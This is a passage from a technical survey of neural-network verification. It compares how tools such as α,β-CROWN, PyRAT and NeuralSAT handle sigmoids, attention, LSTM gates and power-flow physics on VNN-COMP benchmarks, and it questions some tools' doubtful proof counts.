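Splitting each of the 784 sigmoid intervals once would create up to 2^784 cases. Wu and colleagues therefore developed the Marabou loop described earlier, which refines a sigmoid's enclosure only where a false counterexample shows it is too loose.

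They report that the method proved more than existing verifiers on both learned shifts and ordinary robustness properties. This comparison calls for some caution because one published count for Marabou on a sigmoid network is higher than any sound tool could achieve.

The Marabou team proposed these networks as a competition benchmark, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the same network design and task as the 2026 report. Three tools solved all 72 instances in 2025 and six did in 2026, none of them with Marabou's method. These tools include PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which don't split sigmoids, so splitting isn't needed to solve these instances within the limit of five minutes each.

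The most likely reason is that few inputs vary. Halving the range of each of 8 inputs gives 256 boxes, which a GPU can bound in parallel, and each split narrows the intervals of all the sigmoids at once.

Many of the sigmoids probably also contribute little error to begin with. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and a generator produces black with a strongly negative pre-activation, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Two parallel lines only 0.0005 apart can enclose the curve if the pre-activation ranges over [−8, −6], but they have to be 0.2 apart over [−4, 4]. Wide intervals should occur mainly along the edges of the digit, where a shear turns black pixels white. This would explain how SuperSimple proved 83% of the true properties without splitting.

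In 2026, ACT received credit for 64 proofs and one counterexample on this benchmark, and penalties on the other seven instances. A tool that answered "proved" on every instance but one would get the same result. Invalid counterexamples could also have caused the penalties, but the result adds to the doubt about ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers.

A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, not every slanted digit. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a real shifted image will very probably be close to some image from a well-trained generator, but the proof does not formally cover the real image unless the generator can produce it exactly. A failed proof can be more informative, because if the verifier returns a counterexample, someone can look at the generated image and judge whether the classifier misclassified a plausible digit or the generator produced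 an implausible one.

### NN4Sys

NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of ordinary computer systems. A learned index predicts where a database stores a given key, a cardinality estimator predicts how many rows a query will return, and an adaptive bitrate network sets the quality of a video stream. The 2026 edition had two learned indexes, four cardinality estimators and five adaptive bitrate networks, with between 1 and 308 inputs each.

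Some properties limit the prediction error by requiring every input in a given interval to produce an output in another given interval. Others require monotonicity, meaning a larger input must produce a larger output.

The benchmark began in 2021 as six ReLU networks for database indexing, with no sigmoids, as Bak and colleagues describe. A real learned index has two stages, and the first-stage network selects one of several second-stage networks. The 2021 proposers merged the stages into one network by adding hand-made layers. The current version instead trains a single larger network, so a proof about it does not directly apply to a two-stage index that someone might deploy.

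Ladner and colleagues list sigmoid among the operations in NN4Sys, but they don't say which networks contain sigmoids, how many there are or where in the networks they appear. They describe the learned indexes as plain fully connected networks and the other two kinds as more complicated. If an estimator ends in a single sigmoid, its error property compares the sigmoid's output with constants, so the sigmoid can be removed as described above.

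A monotonicity property would need more care because it compares two evaluations of the network. The older file format allowed only one network with one input, so both evaluations had to go into the same file. If that file subtracts one sigmoid output from the other, a verifier that bounds each output separately adds error that it would avoid by comparing the sigmoids' inputs. A user with a similar network can check the exported file for this subtraction and move it before the sigmoids.

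Although the location of the sigmoids is unknown, the results suggest that other factors make these networks difficult to verify. CORA handled the hundreds of sigmoids in the distribution-shift network but solved none of the NN4Sys instances. As the section on tools described, α,β-CROWN did far worse on NN4Sys without its competition settings, and NeuralSAT did better with a longer time limit. PyRAT already supported sigmoids in 2025, but it went from 40 proofs to 163 in the year it moved to a GPU machine.

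None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. For example, PyRAT's developers may have changed its settings as well as its hardware. But together the comparisons suggest that the main difficulties are the number of subproblems a tool must process and finding settings that suit the network. Learned-index properties add to the work because each is a collection of interval pairs, and the verifier has to prove every pair to solve the instance.

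All 194 properties appear to be true, since α,β-CROWN reports a proof of each and no tool has found a counterexample. A tool can therefore score well here without sound reasoning. SobolBox, which bases its claimed proofs on sampling, received credit for 107 instances in 2025 and no penalties.

### The object detector

YOLO networks find and label objects in an image. The competition uses a version of YOLOv2 in which the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and trained it adversarially. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel colour image into a 13-by-13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, each with a position, a confidence score and class scores. In total, it outputs 21,125 numbers describing 845 boxes.

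The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence. The box can differ from one change to another, which makes the property harder to prove than a classifier's, even without smooth operations. Suppose two boxes detect the object with margins x + 0.1 and 0.1 − x, for x in [−1, 1], where a positive margin counts as a detection. One of the margins is always at least 0.1, so the property holds. But each margin can fall to −0.9, so a verifier that checks the boxes separately can't prove the property until it splits the range of x at 0.

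The sigmoids probably matter little here. The standard YOLOv2 design applies them at the output, to the confidence score and the two coordinates of the box's centre. If the exported network includes them, it would have three per box, or 2,535 in all. The confidence threshold could then be applied to the sigmoid's input instead of its output. According to the benchmark's description, the properties use the network's raw outputs, so they may apply before any sigmoid.

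The network may not contain any sigmoids. Its description mentions none, and the only evidence for them is one row in the competition's overview table. That row also lists 1 to 308 inputs, but the input image has 8,112 values. The row for NN4Sys lists the same range, so someone probably copied part of it by mistake.

With that many inputs, splitting the input region is impractical, so a tool has to split neurons. NeuralSAT can split only the ReLUs, but it still proved 64 of 72 instances in 2026, compared with 66 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple, which doesn't branch, proved 8. Most of the gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN therefore comes from splitting ReLUs. The six instances that α,β-CROWN left open have no known counterexample, so they may be true properties that need more time or tighter bounds to prove.

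NNV's lead in 2025 is doubtful because some or all of its 71 answers may have come from its statistical mode. It entered the benchmark again a year later and solved no instances. Its developers may have turned the statistical mode off, but a change in the software or a failure to load the network could also explain the drop. Until someone checks the 2025 log files, α,β-CROWN's 61 is the safer figure for that year.

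## Vision transformers and LSTMs

Sigmoids probably caused little of the difficulty in the distribution-shift network and the object detector. Smooth operations make up much of the computation in transformers and LSTMs, because both architectures multiply quantities that depend on the input. Even α,β-CROWN leaves more than a third of the competition's vision transformer instances unsolved. In research experiments on LSTMs, it solved from 84 of 100 instances for handwritten digits down to 14 of 100 for colour photographs.

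### Bounds for a product

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so a verifier can pass bounds through it without adding any error. In a product xy where both factors vary, it has to enclose a curved surface between planes. If x lies in [a, c] and y lies in [b, d], the surface has two lower planes and two upper planes:

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

xy ≥ dx + cy − cd

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

xy ≤ bx + cy − bc

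Earlier work used one fixed lower plane and one fixed upper plane for each product, chosen to minimise the volume between them. Shi and colleagues point out that the tightest planes for a single product may not give the best bound on the whole network, so GenBaB tunes a mixture of planes instead.

Suppose x is between 0.2 and 0.6 and y is between −1 and 1. The lower planes for the product xy are −x + 0.2y + 0.2 and x + 0.6y − 0.6. At the centre of the box, where x = 0.4 and y = 0, the product is 0, but both lower planes give −0.2 and both upper planes give 0.2. If the verifier halves the range of y, the error at the centre of each half is 0.1. Halving the range of x as well reduces it to 0.05. In general, the error at the centre is a quarter of the box's area.

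The planes also don't account for any connection between the two factors. If x and y both equal an input t in [−1, 1], their product is t², which is never negative. The lower planes become −2t − 1 and 2t − 1, and no mixture of them gives a lower bound above −1. Splitting the range of t at 0 raises the bound to 0, because each half then has a lower plane that is 0 everywhere. Attention often multiplies connected quantities, since both factors are computed from the same image.

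### What attention adds

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called its query, key and value. One attention step then works as follows:

1. Multiply each patch's query by every patch's key, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives a score for each pair of patches.
2. Apply softmax to each patch's scores, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.
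3. Multiply the values by these weights and add them up.

The first and third steps multiply pairs of uncertain numbers. The softmax between them divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

Division can make the bounds very loose. If a patch has two scores, each between −1 and 1, their exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and the sum of the exponentials lies between 0.74 and 5.44. A verifier that used only these ranges would bound the first weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. The true range is 0.12 to 0.88. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential rewrites the weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, and the same range calculation then gives the true range. Linear bounds keep some of the connection between the exponential and the sum, so they are tighter than plain ranges,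 but they still add error at each operation.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This requires squares, a square root and another division. If an entry lies within 1 of the mean and the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1, dividing one range by the other gives an upper bound of 10, but no normalised value in a list of ten numbers can exceed 3. Batch normalisation avoids this loose bound because its mean and standard deviation are fixed after training, so it is a linear layer during verification.

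### The competition's vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team built its 2023 benchmark from very small vision transformers, with batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation, to make verification feasible. The networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The base-size model in the original vision transformer paper has 86 million, over a thousand times as many.

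| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | PGD attacks at 2/255 | PGD attacks at 1/255, with a small penalty for wide interval bounds |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention step. The second network has four times as many patches, so it has sixteen times as many pairs to score.

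Each of the 200 filtered instances has an epsilon of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds. The table shows how many of them each tool proved. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not enter the benchmark that year.

| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 | Unsolved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 123 | 77 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 | 89 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 70 | 130 |
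| NeuralSAT | 67 | 63 | 137 |
| n2v | – | 20 | 180 |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 | 200 |
| NNV | – | 0 | 200 |
| ACT | – | 200 (doubtful) | 0 |

None of the established tools improved between 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT proved four fewer instances, apparently with the same code, so α,β-CROWN's drop of two is probably variation between runs. PyRAT's larger drop of 13 may come from its move to a GPU machine or from changed settings.

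SuperSimple's result of zero shows how much the filter matters. The tool uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, including tuned lines, but it doesn't branch, and its team ran it without a GPU.

ACT's running times are another reason to doubt its 200 proofs. It took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every instance, including those that α,β-CROWN failed to prove in 100 seconds. A tool that has to search would normally take longer on harder instances.

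### Timeouts and other failures

The instance table marks every kind of failure with a dash, but it gives running times for the successful proofs. Each tool's fastest proofs are slower in the second 100 instances than in the first 100, so the first group appears to belong to the two-layer network and the second to the three-layer one. The proof counts for each group are as follows.

| Tool | First 100 instances | Last 100 instances |
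|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 52 | 59 |
| PyRAT | 23 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 44 | 19 |
| n2v | 0 | 20 |

α,β-CROWN proved a little over half of the first group and about two thirds of the second.

The second network is larger, but PyRAT proved twice as many instances for it as for the first. This is probably because the second network was trained with a penalty for wide interval bounds, which favors weights that make the outputs easy to bound. That would directly help PyRAT, which computes bounds with zonotopes.

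NeuralSAT did much worse on the second network, where time was clearly a constraint. It proved 13 instances in about 16 seconds each and the other six in 98 to 100 seconds, just inside the limit. The two clusters suggest that one long computation uses most of the allowed time, so any instance that needed another step after it would have timed out. With ten minutes per instance, NeuralSAT may prove considerably more on such a network than it did in the competition.

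By contrast, a slightly longer time limit would probably not give Vibecheck many more proofs, though its 89 failures may well be timeouts too. It found 110 of its 111 proofs within 58 seconds and only one in the remaining 42. PyRAT might gain a few, since its slowest proofs are more spread out, with the last at 96 seconds.

n2v proved nothing on the first network, not even instances that PyRAT settled in under two seconds. Slow search probably doesn't explain failures on such easy instances. n2v's enclosures may have been too loose, or it may have failed on an operation in that network. On the second network, nearly all of its 20 proofs were on instances that PyRAT settled in about three seconds. This is mild evidence that n2v used a sound enclosure rather than its statistical mode, because there is little reason for the statistical mode to succeed only where zonotope bounds are tight. NNV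 had no successes, so a similar inference isn't possible for it.

The tools also fail on mostly the same instances. PyRAT, NeuralSAT and n2v together proved only one instance that Vibecheck missed. Running several tools on the same transformer is therefore unlikely to settle many more properties than running the best one.

### Research transformers and DeepT

Shi and colleagues tested four other small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, also at epsilon 1/255 but with 300 seconds per instance. They compared their results with those of DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues developed in 2021 to verify transformers, mainly language models. DeepT represents possible values as zonotopes and doesn't branch.

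| Network | Instances | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, bounds only | α,β-CROWN, with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| All | 300 | 2 | 22 | 242 |

α,β-CROWN proved 81% of the instances with branching and 7% without it, a far larger gain than on any of the sigmoid or tanh classifiers. Most of the gain comes from branching on the transformers' ReLUs, since branching on those alone proved 235 instances.

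DeepT's two proofs are a poor measure of its general ability, because Shi and colleagues had already removed every image that plain bound propagation could prove, and DeepT may well be able to prove many of those. The comparison does show that DeepT's more specialised bounds rarely succeed where the plain ones fail. Shi and colleagues also report better results than a 2023 method with bounds designed for softmax. That method handles attention networks but not a complete vision transformer.

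The numbers of layers and heads in a vision transformer are a poor guide to how many instances a verifier can prove. On the research network with two layers and three heads, 90% of instances were proved. α,β-CROWN proved little more than half on the competition network, which appears to have the same numbers of layers and heads. The competition allows a third as much time, its network was trained against larger perturbations, and the patch size may also differ.

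### Larger networks that contain transformers

A second competition benchmark, cGAN, includes transformers in much larger networks, but only five inputs vary. Each network joins a generator to a discriminator. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the input distance throughout a small range of the five inputs.

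The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some use convolutions and others use vision transformers. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 instances and falsified 12, leaving one open. PyRAT also proved 8, and NeuralSAT proved 4. Ladner and colleagues don't break the results down by network, but the two leading tools must each have settled all but at most one of the transformer instances.

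These results are much better than those for the image classifiers, probably because so few inputs vary, as on the distribution-shift benchmark. The tools also have more time per instance, 17 minutes on average. However, most of the answers are counterexamples, so at most eight instances are evidence that the tools can prove properties of large transformers, and some or all of these may be on convolutional networks instead.

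SobolBox, the sampling tool, produces unsound proofs, so it can report a false property as proved. On this benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs and ten counterexamples but also incurred two penalties. The benchmark has at least 12 false properties, so the penalties are probably for the two that it failed to falsify and reported as proved.

Two other benchmarks could make transformer verification seem further along than it is. The overview table lists a vision transformer among the components of LinearizeNN, a set of controllers that steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Bright and nnenum, which support only ReLU networks, solved all 60 of its instances, so the networks almost certainly contain no attention. In safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers, a transformer called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small ReLU network classifies the result. The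 verifier checks only the small network, on boxes that contain the converted versions of some reworded sentences. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, but these results prove nothing about the transformer.

The smart_turn_multimodal benchmark, new in 2026, also provides no evidence about how well tools prove properties, because all 50 of its properties are false. The properties all concern one network, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report, so it is unclear whether the network contains smooth operations. PyRAT and n2v entered every benchmark but solved none of these instances, perhaps because they could not read the network or the property.

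The largest transformers with competition proofs of robustness to changes in every pixel have about 76,000 parameters. The NeuralSAT team's 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*, which Ladner and colleagues cite, proposes an enclosure method aimed at large GPT models.

### LSTMs

At each step, an LSTM computes three gates with sigmoids (f, i and o) and a candidate value g with a tanh. It then updates its memory c and produces an output:

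new c = f · c + i · g

output = o · tanh(new c)

The gate f controls how much of the old memory is kept, i controls how much of the candidate g is added, and o controls how much of the result is output. Each gate works by multiplication, and both factors in each product are uncertain. In i · g, one factor is a sigmoid and the other a tanh, so a verifier has to enclose both curves and the surface of their product.

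The LSTM's output and memory feed into the next step, so any looseness in their bounds carries over. Each unit has five activations and three products per step. A network with 32 units and seven steps therefore has about 1,800 nonlinear operations, many of them in long chains.

One approach is to bound a gate's product directly as a single function of two variables. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how POPQORN did this for LSTMs by bounding the combined surface with planes. Cert-RNN later used zonotopes to track dependencies between variables. PROVER, another specialised verifier for recurrent networks, outperformed POPQORN, and Shi and colleagues chose it for comparison. α,β-CROWN is more general. It relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately and tunes all the relaxations together.

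The comparison uses three LSTMs. The first comes from PROVER's experiments and takes each MNIST digit as seven strips. Shi and colleagues trained the other two on CIFAR-10, with each image divided into four patches.

| Network | Epsilon | Attack limit | PROVER | α,β-CROWN, bounds only | α,β-CROWN, with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 units | 0.01 | 98 | 63 | 82 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 units | 1/255 | 100 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
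| CIFAR-10, 64 units | 1/255 | 100 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

Even without branching, α,β-CROWN proved more than PROVER on all three networks. Tuning general-purpose bounds for the final result evidently helped more here than using specialised bounds for each gate.

The large difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is partly due to the filter, which removed easy images only from the CIFAR-10 sets. The MNIST network is the hardest from PROVER's main experiments. Shi and colleagues left out the others because PROVER already verified more than 90% of those networks' instances, so a small LSTM on a simple task may be quite easy to verify.

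Branching added only two, four and five proofs on the LSTMs, compared with 220 on the transformers. Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the LSTMs' lack of ReLUs probably accounts for much of it. Bounds that loosen over the LSTM's steps would also give the search a poor starting point, as on some of the deep tanh classifiers. If the first tuned bounds don't settle a property, a longer run is therefore less likely to succeed on an LSTM than on a transformer with ReLUs.

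None of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains an LSTM. The developers of PyRAT and NNV both list recurrent networks as supported, but a user would have to run these tools on their own LSTM to find out how tight the bounds are.

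## Networks that predict AC optimal power flow

In ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark of VNN-COMP, the trained network uses only ReLUs. The benchmark's smooth operations, which include sines, cosines, squares and products, come mainly from the physics used to check the network's predictions, whereas in transformers and LSTMs they are part of the trained network. Despite these operations, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances in 2026, a much larger share than on the vision transformers.

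### The problem that the networks solve

AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) is the problem of deciding how much each generator on a grid should produce. The plan has to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line or letting a voltage leave its permitted range. Operators and electricity markets solve it repeatedly as demand changes. The exact problem is nonlinear and non-convex, so solving it takes time, and a solver may stop at a plan that isn't the cheapest. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that a neural network trained on solved cases can predict a plan thousands of times faster. However, the predicted plan is not guaranteed to stay within the limits.

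Engineers model the grid as a set of buses, the points where generators, loads and lines meet. The voltage at a bus alternates, so describing it takes two numbers, a magnitude V and an angle that gives the wave's timing relative to the voltage at a reference bus. Power also has two parts. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth within each cycle and affects the voltages.

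For a line from bus i to bus j, let θ be the angle at i minus the angle at j. Leaving out transformers and the charge that the line itself stores, the active power P and reactive power Q that enter the line at bus i are

P = g·Vᵢ² − Vᵢ·Vⱼ·(g·cos θ + b·sin θ)

Q = −b·Vᵢ² − Vᵢ·Vⱼ·(g·sin θ − b·cos θ)

where g and b are constants of the line. Its thermal limit, which keeps it from overheating, adds two more squares: P² + Q² may not exceed the square of the line's rating.

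Grid engineers usually work in "per unit", where 1 stands for the nominal voltage or an agreed amount of power. With g = 1, b = −10, both voltages at 1 and θ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), P is 1.003. At the other end θ is −0.1, and the same formula gives −0.993. So 1.003 units enter the line, 0.993 leave it, and the line loses 0.010 as heat.

### How the benchmark joins prediction and physics

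Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the benchmark. Each of its networks joins a ReLU part to extra layers that compute the constraint violations, which the property files could not express. Ladner and colleagues list sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines in those layers.

The documentation for AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023), published by a research institute based at Georgia Tech, gives the details for a small grid with 14 buses, 5 generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. The joined network works as follows:

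1. It takes in 22 numbers, the active and reactive demand at each load.
2. The ReLU part predicts the plan, which consists of the active and reactive output of every generator and the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus.
3. The second part computes the active and reactive flow at both ends of every line from the predicted voltages.
4. It then computes how far each flow is from the line's thermal limit, and how far each bus is from balance, meaning that generation minus demand equals the power flowing out into the lines.

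The output has 186 numbers: 38 for the plan, 80 for the flows, 40 for the thermal limits and 28 for the balance.

The power flow equations contain no sigmoid, and the benchmark's description does not explain what the sigmoids do. Sigmoids are often used to keep a prediction between a minimum and a maximum, by computing minimum + (maximum − minimum) · sigmoid(z). If they are used that way here, the predicted outputs and voltages can't leave their limits, so some of the properties below hold by construction.

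The properties cover four kinds of violation:

| Property | What has to hold, within a tolerance |
|---|---|
| Power balance | The net power at each bus equals the sum of the flows in its lines |
| Thermal limits | The flow on each line stays within its limits |
| Generation bounds | Each generator's active and reactive output stays within its limits |
| Voltage bounds | Each voltage magnitude stays within its limits |

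In AI4OPT's example, the balance at a bus may be off by 1% of the demand there, or by 0.001 if that is larger.

The input region is a box around one demand profile known to have a feasible plan, and each load can vary by up to a set percentage. The proposers chose the size of the box and the tolerance by running a simple PGD attack and adjusting both according to how easily it found a violation. The tolerances therefore partly reflect how well one attack worked, and they may not match what a real grid can withstand.

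The benchmark's networks have 22 to 402 inputs and 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. At two inputs per load, 402 inputs correspond to 201 loads. That is close to the 193 loads Giraud and colleagues list for their modified version of a standard 300-bus test grid, so the largest grid in the benchmark is probably the 300-bus one.

### Why the curves cause little trouble

A verifier that bounds each term of a flow equation separately can get a very loose bound on the flow, because the flow is a small difference between large terms. For the same line, suppose the network predicts equal angles at both ends and an equal voltage V, somewhere between 0.99 and 1.01. The reactive flow is then 10V² − 10V², which is exactly 0. A verifier that kept only the range of each term would place both terms between 9.80 and 10.20, and so place the flow between −0.4 and 0.4, which is too loose to be useful for a line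 that typically carries about 1 unit.

Linear relaxations give much tighter bounds. The tangent at V = 1 gives V² ≥ 2V − 1. One of the upper planes for the product of the two voltages is 1.01Vᵢ + 0.99Vⱼ − 0.9999, which becomes 2V − 0.9999 when both voltages are V. Subtracting this from 2V − 1 leaves −0.0001, and multiplying by 10 gives a lower bound of −0.001 on the flow. The same method gives an upper bound of 0.002.

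The error is small because the interval is narrow. Voltages on a working grid stay within a few percent of nominal, and angle differences across a line are usually small. Between 0.1 and 0.3 radians, the sine stays within about 0.001 of the chord between its endpoints. In the sine classifiers for CIFAR-10, by contrast, one interval can contain both a peak and a trough.

These figures assume that the bounds on the predicted voltages are already tight. How tight they are depends on the ReLU part and the size of the demand box. Splitting that box is rarely practical, because even the smallest grid has 22 inputs.

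### Results from 2023 to 2026

The first version of the benchmark, in 2023, had 23 instances. Shi and colleagues report that GenBaB proved 22 and an attack falsified the other. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the networks in the same words as *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, but the set has since grown to 69 instances. The change probably came in 2024, since the current version is named ml4acopf_2024.

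The table gives the results on the larger set. The 2025 figures, from Kaulen and colleagues, combine proofs and counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not enter the benchmark that year.

| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 | Falsified in 2026 | Unsolved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 63 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 34 | 6 | 29 |
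| NNV | 17 | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | – | 17 | 0 | 52 |
| n2v | – | 13 | 3 | 53 |
| SobolBox | 57 (54 not proofs) | 0 | 3 | 66 |

Most of the 54 proofs that SobolBox claimed in 2025 on the basis of sampling were probably right. If the instances stayed the same, the 2026 results imply that at most four of the claims were false. These would be the three violated properties that SobolBox did not falsify and the one instance that no tool has settled. But an operator in 2025 could not have known this from SobolBox's answers.

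The time limit in 2026 averaged ten minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN finished at least 48 of its 62 proofs in under three seconds, and its slowest took 308 seconds. Vibecheck was often faster, at about 0.2 seconds, and it took 14 seconds on the instance that took α,β-CROWN 308. But α,β-CROWN proved two properties that no other tool could, in 72 and 100 seconds. No tool solved the one instance that α,β-CROWN left open, so running several verifiers side by side would have saved some time but would not have solved any more instances.

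More time would probably not have helped the next two tools much either. PyRAT's slowest proof took 17 seconds and NeuralSAT's took 32, and neither completed another in the remaining nine minutes or so. This is consistent with how they branch, since neither can directly split a curve deep in the second part, but bounds that are too loose from the start, or a failure on one of the networks, could produce the same result. n2v, however, completed one proof after 534 seconds, so a longer limit might have given it a few more.

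The benchmark used a single PGD run to remove properties with easy counterexamples, but this attack was evidently weak. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each falsified six of the remaining properties, and α,β-CROWN took about half a second or less on each. SobolBox found two of the same violations within a second by sampling. A single PGD run is therefore a poor filter for similar test sets.

The competition's results do not identify the grid behind each instance, so they can't show whether the slow instances belong to the larger grids.

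### Do smooth and piecewise-linear versions differ?

The benchmark has 23 property files, nine networks and 69 instances. Since 69 is three times 23, each property probably applies to three networks, which would mean three grids with three networks each. If some of those networks replaced the smooth operations with piecewise-linear approximations, the benchmark would test the same property on smooth and piecewise-linear versions of the same model, which is rare. The difference in solve rates would then show how much harder the smooth operations make verification.

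Ladner and colleagues do not explain how the nine networks differ, but their instance table contains some clues. Instances 0 to 14 and 23 to 37 (the table counts from 0) have almost the same results in the same order. For α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV, the successes and failures in the two groups match exactly. These are very likely the same 15 properties on two related networks. A third group, 42 to 55, also stands out.

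| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV | n2v | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 (15) | 15 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 23 to 37 (15) | 15 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 42 to 55 (14) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

SuperSimple proved every instance in the third group and none in the first two, while NNV solved eight instances in each of the first two groups and none in the third. Loose bounds are unlikely to explain SuperSimple's failures, because the tool begins with a PGD attack yet missed the violations in the first two groups that SobolBox found within a second. More likely, SuperSimple could not process those networks, and NNV could not process the ones in the third group. The third group's networks therefore probably contain different operations from the others, or at least have them written differently in the ONNX file.

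For the four leading tools, all three groups were about equally hard. If the groups include both smooth and piecewise-linear versions, then smoothness makes this benchmark almost no harder for these tools, which would fit the narrow intervals described above. But all three groups could be smooth, in which case the table gives no evidence about the effect of smoothness.

The organisers publish the networks and every tool's raw results, so listing the operations in each of the nine ONNX files and matching them to the results should settle this quickly. A piecewise-linear version would have no sine, cosine, sigmoid or square, and no product of two variables. A proof on such a version would also concern approximate physics, and would carry over to the real equations only with a bound on the approximation error.

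### Removing the sine and cosine

The earliest work with α,β-CROWN on power grids avoided nonlinear equations by using a simpler model of the grid, DC optimal power flow. In this model, every voltage is set to 1 and the angles are assumed to be small enough to replace cos θ by 1 and sin θ by θ. The equation for P then becomes −b·θ, which is linear. For the example line, it gives no losses and a flow of 1.000 instead of 1.003.

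*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses the DC model. It converts a set of possible violations into extra ReLU layers, so that the verifier can search for the worst one in a single run. The conversion is exact because the larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). The method suits operators who already plan with the DC model, but it cannot check voltage magnitudes or reactive power, which that model leaves out.

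Giraud and colleagues keep the full AC equations but write them differently. Instead of a magnitude and an angle, their "voltage network" predicts e = V·cos(angle) and f = V·sin(angle) for every bus. The terms that contained the sine and cosine of θ become

Vᵢ·Vⱼ·cos θ = eᵢ·eⱼ + fᵢ·fⱼ

Vᵢ·Vⱼ·sin θ = fᵢ·eⱼ − eᵢ·fⱼ

so the flow equations need only squares and products. Each constraint also depends on just a few of the outputs. To check one line, the verifier needs the four numbers for its two ends and can ignore the part of the network that serves only other buses. The drawback is that the network must predict the state of the whole grid, which, according to Giraud and colleagues, lengthens training and loosens the bounds.

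They compare it with a "power network" that predicts only the generators' active power and voltages, and a conventional power flow solver computes the rest. The solver works by repeated approximation, so there is no fixed sequence of operations through which a verifier can propagate bounds. The verifier can therefore check the power network's own outputs but not the resulting line flows.

### Training with guaranteed bounds

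Giraud and colleagues trained both kinds of network for grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Every network has three hidden layers with at most 250 neurons each. For each grid, they also trained versions with an extra penalty equal to an upper bound on the worst violation in the input region. They computed this bound with plain bound propagation, which is differentiable, so training can reduce the bound.

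The planes that bound the products are tight only over narrow ranges, so training of the voltage network penalises voltages and currents from epoch 50 and adds the generators' power, which is a product of the two, only after epoch 300. At epoch 500 it sets half of the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further.

During training, an approximation replaces the voltage magnitude √(e² + f²). Its upper bound is the larger of |e| and |f| plus 0.414 times the smaller. For e = 1 and f = 0.1, this gives 1.041 instead of 1.005, an error of almost 4%. An error that large would take up much of the permitted voltage range, so the final verification uses the exact equations.

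For that final step, Giraud and colleagues ask how large a violation can get, where the competition asks only whether it stays under a fixed tolerance. They find the answer with a binary search:

1. Start with a lower value of 0 and a ceiling that is high enough to be safe.
2. Ask α,β-CROWN to prove that the violation never exceeds the midpoint.
3. If it succeeds, lower the ceiling to the midpoint. If it finds a counterexample, raise the lower value to the violation found. If it times out, raise the lower value to the midpoint and leave the ceiling alone.
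4. Stop when the two values are close enough or the total time runs out, and report the ceiling.

Every reported ceiling is a proved bound, and it remains valid but looser if the verifier times out. The same procedure would work for any network with a numerical output, and the bounds it produces are often more useful than a list of which properties a verifier settled.

The input region, which covers every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, is also much larger than a small box around one profile. Over this region, the extra penalty cut the power networks' certified violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. The certified violation of generator voltage limits was at most 0.1 per unit on all four grids, and 0 on the 118-bus grid.

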